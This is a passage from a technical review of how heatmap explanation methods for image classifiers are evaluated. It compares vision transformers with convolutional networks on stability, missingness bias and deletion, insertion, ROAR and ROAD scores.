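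Four of the seven methods are variations on earlier ones. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image. Blur IG and Guided IG are forms of Integrated Gradients that take different paths to the real image. Blur IG gradually sharpens a blurred copy, while Guided IG changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Grad-CAM++ adds higher-order derivatives to Grad-CAM's weights. According to the *COSE* supplement, the image changes included shifts of up to 32 pixels, rotations of up to 135 degrees, and changes in brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. Each combination of method, network version and collection had 3,060 or 30,600 test cases, depending on the method's speed.

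Averaging the published scores over the five collections gives these percentages, where higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 68.7 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| Blur IG | 66.0 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.6 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 61.3 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| LIME | 61.1 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 58.6 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 42.9 |
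| Guided IG | 58.4 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| All seven | 62.8 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 |

ViT-B/16 beats ResNet-50 in all 35 combinations of method and collection, and Swin-T beats it in 34. The transformers' lead comes mainly from sensitivity. Daroya and colleagues found the convolutional networks slightly ahead on consistency for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and on the bird pictures.

### ConvNeXt against ResNet-50

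The result is much less clear for ConvNeXt, which beats both transformers on all five collections with Grad-CAM++. The convolutional networks still average lower than the transformers with this method, about 53 against 57, but only because ResNet-50 does so badly. Grad-CAM++ may also put the transformers at a disadvantage, since Nishankar and colleagues found it unstable on ViT-B/16.

Over all seven methods, ConvNeXt is 0.7 points behind Swin-T and 5.9 points ahead of ResNet-50. The gap between the two convolutional networks is larger than the 4.7 points between the average convolutional network and the average transformer. ConvNeXt beats Swin-T in 11 of the 35 combinations and ViT-B/16 in seven. Someone who had tested only ConvNeXt and Swin-T would probably have reported a small difference that depends on the method.

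Daroya and colleagues state that transformers have the higher average for every collection and method. For Guided IG on the flower pictures, that depends on how one averages the scores. If the four networks count equally, the convolutional networks lead by 56.8 to 56.3. The overall scores in the published table fit an average over the 11 trained versions, which puts the transformers ahead by 57.4 to 56.5. That average counts ResNet-50 three times and ConvNeXt twice, which favours the transformers whenever ResNet-50 is the weaker of the two.

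One of the two ConvNeXt versions was also a poor classifier. According to the *COSE* code page, the self-supervised version averaged about 68% accuracy over the five collections and classified fewer than half of the flowers correctly, while the version trained with labels averaged 89%. Daroya and colleagues had aimed for an average of at least 75% from every network. It is unclear whether the weak version raised or lowered ConvNeXt's scores, but it makes them harder to interpret.

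The bird species collection also lowers ResNet-50's Grad-CAM average considerably. ResNet-50 scored 44.0 on the birds and about 62 on each of the other four collections. Without the birds, Swin-T's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.6. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM marks areas too large to tell similar species apart, but the other three networks all scored above 60 on the birds.

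*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) also suggests that ConvNeXt has more in common with Swin than with ResNet-50. Ye and Farnia used SSIM to compare plain gradient maps of the same ImageNet pictures from different networks. The similarity was 0.201 between the smallest ConvNeXt and Swin-T, but only 0.102 between that ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and 0.095 between Swin-T and ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients gave the same order. These values are all low, but they fit a division between older and newer networks better than one between convolution and attention. ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 also differ in normalisation and training, so convolution is only one of several possible reasons for ResNet-50's low scores.

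### The global-view explanation

Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers may do better because attention gives them a global view of the image, while convolution uses local operations that limit the information available to a heatmap method. They do not test this explanation, and their results fit it only partly. ViT-B/16, which has global attention in every layer, has the highest average. But Swin-T, which computes attention inside small windows, still beats ResNet-50 almost everywhere, and ConvNeXt, which has no attention, does nearly as well as Swin-T.

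They also speculated that self-supervised transformers would do better than supervised ones, because self-supervised training makes a network learn patterns common to a class. The supplement reports no significant difference between the two, so whatever gives self-supervised transformers clearer object outlines does not seem to raise COSE. The larger ResNet-101 and ViT-L/16 scored about the same as ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

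### Why a high score need not mean a faithful map

COSE doesn't measure whether the marked region drives the output. If every heatmap were inverted, so that the most important pixels became the least important, the variances and covariance of any two maps would stay the same. Their SSIM would also be exactly the same if the two maps had the same average value. COSE would therefore be nearly the same for a perfectly faithful method and its exact opposite, while a deletion test would distinguish them.

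A faithful map also does not always behave as COSE requires. Daroya and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with a photograph of a flamingo that the network mistook for an ibis after a change to the image. The Grad-CAM map changed as well, which improves its score. But a network might use the bird's beak for both answers, and a faithful map would then mark the beak both times and score worse. The reverse can happen with consistency. The network may still label a rotated flamingo "flamingo" but rely on its legs instead of its neck, and a map that correctly showed the switch would score worse.

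SSIM can also mislead, because broad, smooth maps tend to look alike. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. For Grad-CAM, the average SSIM was 0.87, but the overlap between the 500 highest-scored pixels, about 1% of the image, was only 0.11. For plain gradients, the average SSIM was 0.16 and the overlap was 0.06. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to the block-like patterns in Grad-CAM maps.

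Smoother maps do not necessarily score higher on COSE, because when maps always look alike, their lower sensitivity offsets their higher consistency. This seems to affect Grad-CAM++. In one published example, its map from a network 10% of the way through training differed from the final map by only 0.13, compared with 0.45 for Grad-CAM. SSIM does not explain why Grad-CAM has the highest overall score of the seven methods. When Daroya and colleagues used a rank correlation instead, Grad-CAM's average rose from 64.7% to 77.8%, while five of the other six methods moved by about two points or less. They did not split these averages by network, so it is unclear how the transformers' lead would change.

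The constant C₂ in SSIM may also affect COSE scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that two unrelated maps with equal averages have an expected SSIM of C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). Daroya and colleagues give C₂ as 0.03. With that value, two unrelated maps score 0.6 if each has a variance of 0.01, and only 0.23 if each has a variance of 0.05. Networks could therefore get different COSE scores just because their heatmaps differ in contrast. The effect would be much smaller if the software used 0.0009, the usual value of C₂ for maps between 0 and 1, instead of the printed 0.03.

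Binder and colleagues also compared a test based on random weights with one that covers image regions with blur. Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient method) and several forms of LRP did poorly on the random-weights test but clearly beat plain gradients on the blur test. This is partly because random noise scores very well on a test that only measures whether maps change. COSE is less vulnerable to this problem because noise would score poorly on consistency, but half of the COSE score still rewards change.

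Evidence from convolutional networks suggests that stability and faithfulness are largely separate. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine heatmap methods and three meaningless ones with 14 tests. They found no significant correlation between the tests of stability, response to changed weights and faithfulness. A fixed blob in the centre of the image came first on two of the three stability tests. The faithfulness tests were also unreliable, and some ranked a random map highly, which would weaken any correlation. In a separate benchmark of convolutional image classifiers, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), LRP tied for first on robustness but ranked near the bottom on faithfulness, while Grad-CAM did well on both. On three-dimensional scans, however, LRP ranked low on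 both and Grad-CAM came last on faithfulness.

Stability also depends heavily on the heatmap method. In *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for transformers, maps from one Swin-T kept a rank correlation of about 0.90 when the image shifted, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map from the same network. *DAVE* (2026) builds consistency into the method by filtering a vision transformer's maps to keep the parts that move with the image under small spatial changes. This may well remove artefacts, but it would presumably raise consistency even if the remaining map marked the wrong region. Ye and Farnia found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image made maps from separately trained networks more alike, but moved each map further from its own network's actual gradient.

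## What happens when patches are removed: the 2022 MIT and Microsoft experiments

Daroya and colleagues kept their test images whole because a network may respond abnormally to an image with parts removed. LIME, RISE and any direct test of faithfulness all require such images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft Research measured how much the missing parts distort a network's predictions. They named this distortion missingness bias and found it severe in ResNet-50 but slight in a vision transformer of similar size.

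### Filler and dropped tokens

A convolutional filter multiplies every cell in a small square of the grid by a weight and adds up the results. Every cell must contain a number, and no value marks a cell as missing. Software that removes a region from ResNet-50's input must therefore fill it with something, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the region. The network then processes the filler as image content. For example, filters that detect edges respond to the sharp edges of a black square as they would to the edges of an object.

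ViT-B/16 and the smaller ViT-S need the full grid only at the start, when they turn patches into tokens. Their attention layers accept any number of tokens. To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token after the network has added the position codes and before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their codes, which mark where each patch was in the original image. Suppose the class token would have given three patches first-layer attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the third patch, the softmax is calculated from the other two alone and gives them weights of 0.625 and 0.375.

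This method, token dropping, can only remove whole patches. When a region covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so the transformer loses slightly more of the image than ResNet-50 does. The method also does not suit every transformer. Swin merges neighbouring cells between stages, so it needs a complete grid, much as a convolutional network does.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

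The main comparison is between ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, with 22 million. Jain and colleagues trained both on ImageNet with the same basic augmentation, random crops and horizontal flips. Many transformers are trained with much heavier augmentation, which could itself make them more accurate on damaged images. The rest of the training differed, because each network used the usual recipe for its type.

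The researchers took 10,000 images, every fifth one in ImageNet's validation set, and removed 16-pixel patches step by step. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They tested three removal orders, which were random, most salient first and least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the patches using the saliency map of a standard ResNet-50.

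In one example, the researchers removed patches from a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 labelled the damaged versions "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on which ones were missing. ViT-S labelled them "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

The same drift appeared across the whole test set. When half of the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes, as expected for a test set with roughly equal numbers of images in each class.

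ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Those patches are mostly background, so removing them should have little effect. The saliency ranking came from a ResNet-50, so if the order favoured either network, it should have favoured ResNet-50. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image removed.

Because a changed prediction can still be sensible, Jain and colleagues compared each new label with the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the originals, while ViT-S's were still related.

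Other networks gave similar results. ResNet-18 did worse than a tiny vision transformer, and VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks all did worse than ViT-S. Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still listed the same remaining objects. ViT-S was again the more consistent.

### LIME maps from damaged images

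Jain and colleagues made each LIME map from 1,000 copies of an image, removing random patches instead of superpixels. If missing patches push the network towards predicting "crossword puzzle" regardless of their position, the copies give LIME's linear model little information about which patches matter.

The researchers first made maps for ResNet-50 with eight filler colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For all 28 pairs of colours, they measured how much the highest-ranked patches overlapped. The agreement was hardly better than between random maps, so a developer who switched from black filler to white would get a largely different explanation of the same prediction. The ViT-S maps agreed perfectly because token dropping uses no filler colour, which removes an arbitrary choice but doesn't show that the maps are right.

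A second experiment came closer to faithfulness. Jain and colleagues removed the k highest-scored patches and counted how many predictions survived; a better map should make them change sooner. They tried four maps on each network:

- the network's own LIME map
- a map from a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start
- a map from the other kind of network
- a random map

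On ResNet-50, removing patches changed the predictions at about the same rate whichever of the four maps was used to choose them. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the most predictions and its twin's map the second most, while the ResNet-50 map and the random map changed few.

If black patches change ResNet-50's prediction wherever they fall, even a perfect map may look no better than a random one, so the test cannot show whether the network's maps are wrong. The disagreement between filler colours is better evidence against them, although each map might correctly describe how the network reacts to one particular colour. For ViT-S, token dropping both produced the maps and tested them. The maps therefore predict what happens when tokens are missing, which may differ from what happens when, for example, another object covers that part of the scene.

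These experiments concern heatmap methods that remove parts of the image. Jain and colleagues also tried a method that learns the smallest mask that changes a prediction, and its maps for ResNet-50 again did no better than random ones. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM remove nothing, so missingness bias does not affect their maps, though it does affect any test of those maps that removes parts of the image.

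### Training and the choice of removal

The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also ran ViT-S with blacked-out patches. On every measure, it drifted much less than ResNet-50 but more than ViT-S with dropped tokens. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer as they trained it, and dropping tokens adds to it.

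Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues had already measured this tolerance for removal in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), by setting random patches to zero in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With half of each image removed, DeiT-S still classified 70% correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with nine-tenths removed. The researchers also correlated each network's final features for the damaged image with those for the intact one. With half of the image removed, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

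DeiT's training probably accounts for part of this gap. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that augmentation with blank areas makes DeiT more robust than a plain vision transformer. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained with such augmentation and found that missing patches degraded its performance much less.

Jain and colleagues had found much the same when they retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet-50 kept far more of its predictions. Its LIME maps also became distinguishable in the top-k test, with its own map doing best. ViT-S hardly changed. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to tolerate missing patches, and the original ResNet-50 did not tolerate them largely because of how it was trained. But retraining produces a different network, and a good map of the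 new one may not explain the old one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi get much of the benefit without retraining, through a procedure they call layer masking. At every layer, it works as follows:

1. Fill the cells just inside the hole with the average of their visible neighbours, so that there is no sharp edge.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Keep the output cells that depend on at least one visible cell, and blank out the rest.

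At the end, the network averages only the cells that remain. A standard ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half of the patches removed at random.

The table gives their results for ResNet-50 with 16-pixel patches. The first two columns of numbers show the area under the accuracy curve as patches are removed, and higher values mean more tolerance of missing patches. The last column shows the accuracy left after removing the 20 patches that LIME ranks highest, and lower values mean a better map.

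| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | After removing LIME's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.701 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.609 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.334 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches hurt ResNet-50 more than removing the most important ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while salient patches tend to form one solid area. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first hurt more, as expected. The improvement in LIME is also convincing, because the test in the last column used grey filler for all three maps, which gave layer masking no advantage.

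DeiT still tolerated missing patches better than ResNet-50 with layer masking, though DeiT also benefited from its training. Even a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches as augmentation could use the shape of a hole as a clue, for example when the missing object was a pair of sunglasses.

Jain and colleagues found less bias in ResNet-50 when they removed very large patches, up to 56 pixels wide. Blurring patches also caused less bias than replacing them with a flat colour, but a blurred region still contains information, and the researchers could often guess the label of a fully blurred picture.

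### Newer networks

Newer convolutional networks share only part of the weakness of ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tests networks on images with random patches removed. All the networks named here started above 90% accuracy. At the heaviest removal, ResNet-50 scored 1.1%, while the smallest ConvNeXt scored 57.6% and the next size up 60.2%. Both ConvNeXt scores are close to the tiny vision transformer's 61.3% but below ViT-S's 76.6%. The three sizes of Swin scored between 87.8% and 90.4%.

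Swin's lead over ConvNeXt is hard to attribute to token dropping or global attention, since Swin normally uses neither. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found a similar gap. Swin often still classified images correctly with 75% of the image missing in random patches, while ConvNeXt's accuracy collapsed with much less missing. But when one object partly hid another, ConvNeXt and a newer version of Swin performed almost identically.

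A 2025 test points the same way. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, compared networks from CLIP, a project that trained image classifiers on captions. An enlarged ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 had the same accuracy on intact pictures, 34.8%. The researchers covered the pictures with grey in five patterns, from 0% to 100% of the area. The scores are average accuracy over all these levels, as a percentage of accuracy on the intact pictures:

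| Pattern | Enlarged ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (dots of 1 to 3 pixels) | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Rain (thin streaks) | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Random squares | 48.9 | 64.5 |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| One side covered | 72.2 | 74.8 |

The transformer's lead is about 22 points when the damage is fine and scattered but under 3 points when one solid region is removed, so a heatmap method that removes many small pieces will probably favour transformers more than one that removes a single block. The test was small, with one run per network and 18 classes of about 50 pictures each, and not all the pictures were used for testing. It also used an old convolutional design. Training made a difference among the transformers. Of two with just over 300 million parameters, the one with the newer training method averaged 71.8 and the other 65.1.

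### Heatmap methods that drop tokens

Two methods use token removal to make better heatmaps for vision transformers. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, adapt the idea behind RISE. Their method, TIS, replaces both the random masks and the filler:

1. Run the whole image through the transformer and collect the activations of the patch tokens at every layer. Each activation channel gives one value per patch, so it amounts to a small map of the image.
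2. Group these maps into 1,024 clusters and take the average map of each.
3. For every average map, keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the other 98.
4. Run the transformer on each reduced set of tokens and record the probability of the class.
5. Score each patch by the average probability over the sets that included it.

The score of patch i is Σⱼ wⱼMᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where wⱼ is the class probability for set j, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if set j includes patch i and 0 if not. As in RISE, the division corrects for how often a patch is visible. Each run is faster than a run on all the patches because the network processes half as many tokens.

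Englebert and colleagues tested TIS on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B with 5,000 ImageNet pictures. It beat earlier methods for transformers on several measures, including deletion, insertion and a localisation test. The deletion and insertion tests used four kinds of filler instead of dropping tokens as TIS does, so its lead did not come from a match between test and method. All the tests were on transformers, however, so they do not show whether TIS maps are better or worse than the best maps for a convolutional network.

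Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are patches and the payoff v(S) is the class probability when only the patches in set S are present. The value of patch i among d patches is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S without patch i, and C(d − 1, |S|) counts the sets of that size. Suppose an image has two patches and the probability is 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Patch A adds 0.5 on its own and 0.4 when B is already there, so its value is 0.45. The value of B is 0.35. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8.

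With 196 patches, there are too many sets to try. Covert and colleagues train a second transformer to estimate the values in one pass. They report that its estimates are about as accurate as those of a standard sampling method that runs the classifier 120,000 times per image. They remove patches by setting the attention scores of their tokens to a large negative number before the softmax, which has the same effect as dropping the tokens.

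Their deletion scores (lower is better) come from ViT-Base classifiers for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and for MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays:

| Method | ImageNette | MURA |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley estimates | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.793 | 0.592 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 |
| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 |
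| Grad-CAM | 0.937 | 0.681 |
| Random map | 0.951 | 0.847 |

Even the best ImageNette score looks poor next to the roughly 0.1 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, because the ImageNette classifier's confidence stays high until few patches are left.

### Whether dropping a token is neutral

Covert and colleagues disagree with Jain and colleagues on one important point. They argue that a reduced set of tokens is unfamiliar to an ordinary vision transformer, which always has all its tokens during training. Covert and colleagues removed random patches and measured how far the class probabilities moved from those for the full image. Most removal methods worked well with under a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions drifted increasingly far, even with masked attention, unless they had fine-tuned the network on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, masked attention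 and blacked-out patches did about equally well.

The two studies may differ because Jain and colleagues mainly counted changes in the top label, while Covert and colleagues compared all the probabilities. The top label can stay the same even when its probability drops substantially. This difference matters for heatmaps because RISE and Shapley values use probabilities. A careful Shapley map may therefore explain a fine-tuned copy of the classifier rather than the original, an objection that also applies to a retrained ResNet-50.

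More recent evidence from medicine also suggests that token dropping does not fully remove missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images. In one example, the network detected a tumour in the full brain scan but classified the scan as healthy after black patches covered irrelevant areas, even though the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias as the divergence between the network's class prediction frequencies on damaged and intact images, where zero means no shift.

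On the chest X-rays, this measure was 0.170 with black patches and 0.150 when the network masked attention to the missing patches, as Jain and colleagues recommend. Retraining with missing patches lowered it to 0.027. Some of the shift may be legitimate, because an X-ray without its diseased region may give no reason to predict disease. But masking attention helped much less here than it did on ImageNet.

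Sridhar and colleagues reduced the measure further, to 0.009, by correcting the network's outputs without changing the network. They replace the list of class scores z with Wz + b, and fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged image matches the original prediction for the intact one. On the brain scans, LIME maps of the corrected classifier were also better at identifying patches that could preserve the prediction on their own. The correction needs only the class scores, so it could also be applied to a convolutional network, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test one. They say that nobody yet knows how missingness bias varies with architecture and the variety of the images.

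## How tolerance of missing patches changes deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion scores measure a network's confidence on images with missing patches, so they depend on how well the network tolerates missing patches as well as on the quality of its heatmaps. A network that loses confidence whenever patches are missing has a smaller area under both curves, which counts as better on deletion and worse on insertion.

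### Two invented networks

A calculation with two invented networks, T and C, shows how large the effect can be. Both classify an image of ten equal patches. Two patches each carry half of the evidence, and the other eight carry none. A network's confidence is the share of the evidence still in the image, multiplied by a tolerance factor. This factor is always 1 for T. It is max(0, 1 − 2r) for C, where r is the fraction of patches removed, so it drops by 0.2 with each missing patch and reaches zero when five are missing.

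A perfect heatmap ranks the two important patches first. On the deletion test, T's confidence drops from 1 to 0.5 to 0 and stays there. With steps of one patch and the trapezoid rule, the area under the curve is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.10. C's confidence after the first step is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its area is 0.09.

On the insertion test, T reaches full confidence once the two important patches are restored, and it scores 0.90. C also has all the evidence at that point, but its tolerance factor is zero because eight patches are still missing. Its confidence stays at zero through the fifth patch, then rises by 0.2 with each patch to reach 1 at the tenth, for a score of 0.25.

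A random map leaves an average share of 1 − r of the evidence, so T's expected confidence falls in a straight line. C's follows (1 − r)(1 − 2r), or 1, 0.72, 0.48, 0.28, 0.12 and 0. Insertion reverses these averages, so each model's expected score is the same on both tests.

| Heatmap | Network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | T | 0.10 | 0.90 |
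| Perfect | C | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Random | T | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random | C | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Deletion gives the two networks nearly the same score when the maps are perfect, but it favors C when they are poor. For example, a decent map on T that ranks the important patches second and fourth scores 0.25, which is worse than a random map on C. Insertion favors T so strongly that a random map on T scores twice as high as a perfect map on C.

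The gap in score between a perfect map and a random one is also smaller for C than for T. It is 0.40 on both tests for T, but only 0.12 on deletion and 0.04 on insertion for C. With gaps this small, noise could easily hide real differences between heatmap methods.

ResNet-50 tolerates one solid black area better than scattered black squares, so its tolerance would depend on the shape of the heatmap as well as the number of missing patches.

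### Confidence and unequal removal

Differences in calibration, which is how well a network's probabilities match how often it is right, also distort the comparison. Dividing each curve by the network's confidence on the intact image removes this distortion if one network's probabilities are a fixed fraction of the other's, but they rarely are.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the correct one leads by 4 points before the softmax. Removing one of two important patches cuts the lead to 2, and removing both cuts it to 0. The softmax turns these leads into probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. Halving all the class scores changes no predicted label, but the probabilities become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The two curves still differ after each is divided by its starting value, with later values of 0.90 and 0.51 for the original network and 0.83 and 0.57 for the halved one.

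Hesse and colleagues discuss another workaround, which is to test only the 250 images that a network classifies correctly with the most confidence. They object that these images may not represent the rest.

A comparison can also go wrong if it blacks out patches for a convolutional network but drops tokens for a transformer. Suppose T's tolerance factor is 1 with dropped tokens but 1 − r with black patches. Switching to black patches then lowers the insertion score of its perfect map from 0.90 to 0.495, and that of a random map from 0.50 to 0.335, even though the network and the maps are the same.

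Removing patches differently for each network is reasonable for testing which one is easier to probe with missing patches, which was one of Jain and colleagues' aims. It is unsuitable for comparing heatmap quality, because the transformer gets a gentler test that improves its heatmaps' scores. Blacking out patches for both networks makes the procedure the same, but it still affects the two networks differently.

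### Subtracting the score of a random map

The easiest correction is to run the same test with a random map and report how much better the heatmap scores. *EvalAttAI* (2023) does this for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, using random noise as the map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a similar control to show that missingness bias causes part of the fall in confidence.

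Extreme deletion scores are hard to interpret without a random map's score on the same model. The best deletion score in the ImageNette test by Covert and colleagues was high, at 0.691, but still 0.26 better than a random map's on the same transformer. Petsiuk and colleagues' table includes no random-map baseline for the ResNet-50 scores of about 0.1, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contributed to those low scores.

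The random baseline also shows when a test no longer works. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that with the fillers that confused networks most, random rankings consistently beat established heatmap methods, whether the test removed the most or the least important regions first.

However, subtracting the baseline does not put T and C on the same scale. Random maps now score zero on both, but a perfect map gains 0.40 on T's deletion test and only 0.12 on C's. Blücher and colleagues point out that the gain on deletion can never exceed the baseline, because confidence cannot fall below zero. An intolerant network has a low baseline, so even a perfect map can gain only a little.

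Dividing by the random map's score doesn't solve this either, because the perfect map's deletion score is 20% of the random map's on T and 43% on C. Expressing each score as a share of the distance from the random map's score to the perfect map's would treat the two networks equally, but nobody knows the perfect map for a real network.

Two reasonable corrections can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tests pruned vision transformers, which have had most of their weights removed, and trains some of them to imitate another network's outputs. This training raised the insertion gain over random maps by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed, but insertion divided by confidence on the intact image fell in both cases.

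### Changing the filler

Repeating a test with several fillers shows whether the result depends on the choice of filler. Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the removal test from five fillers, four patch counts and two ResNet-50s, and used each to rank the same heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. They got 17 different rankings removing the most important regions first and 23 removing the least important first. A researcher could choose a version that favours almost any method.

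In the same study, the choice of filler changed the random-map baseline most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the regions' shape. The network can still matter a lot with a particular filler. When the filler was the dataset's average colour, a standard ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly, while one trained with a newer recipe stayed confident even on heavily damaged images. Both have the same architecture, so the difference comes from training.

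Averaging scores over several ways of filling the missing patches makes the result less arbitrary, but the average is still biased if one network is less tolerant of all of them. Filling with blur can also make an important region appear unimportant, because some of the region's content remains.

Generative infill replaces the missing region with invented but plausible content. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, using a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion infill gave the highest random-map baselines for both ResNet-50s. On a vision transformer, it had nearly the same effect on the output and internal activations as token dropping. It may therefore be the removal method that comes closest to working equally well on both kinds of network.

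Filling the gaps with a generator is also slow, and the generator can restore the evidence that was removed. If a dog's head is missing but its body is visible, the generator may well add a new head. The classifier would then remain confident, so the head would seem unimportant. The generator can also add an object of another class. Realistic pixels alone are not enough, since patches from other photographs made the networks lose confidence quickly, presumably because they contradicted the rest of the picture.

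*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that unfamiliar images can make poor heatmaps look superior, and proposes a test that perturbs pixels instead of removing them.

### Retraining and the shape of the mask

Another remedy is to make the damage familiar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

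1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels in each image with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat for larger shares. A better heatmap method makes accuracy fall sooner.

The original ROAR procedure trains five networks for each combination of heatmap method and share of removed pixels. Because this takes so much computation, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on the small CIFAR-10 images.

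ROAR also measures something slightly different, because the new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored. If two regions contain the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. Hesse and colleagues add that each heatmap method is tested on its own retrained network, so even methods for the same classifier are not tested equally. Retraining would probably narrow the difference in tolerance between transformers and convolutional networks, but it would also replace both networks.

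Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good heatmap highlights removes the object, but the position of the hole still shows which side it was on. The retrained network therefore stays accurate, and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

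To measure how much information leaks this way, they trained a small ResNet on black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels of the CIFAR-10 pictures the heatmaps had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

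Pixels can be removed starting with the most important or the least important. With a constant filler, the rankings of eight heatmap methods under these two orders had almost no correlation. With the new infill, the correlation was about 0.6. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

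ROAD measures accuracy instead of probability, so halving all the class scores, as in the calibration example, would not affect it. But it doesn't make two networks equally tolerant of missing patches, and it can give smoother maps higher scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that blurring a finished heatmap often improves its ROAR and ROAD scores, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. This could bias a comparison of Grad-CAM maps, because ResNet-50's coarser grid gives a smoother map than ViT-B/16's.

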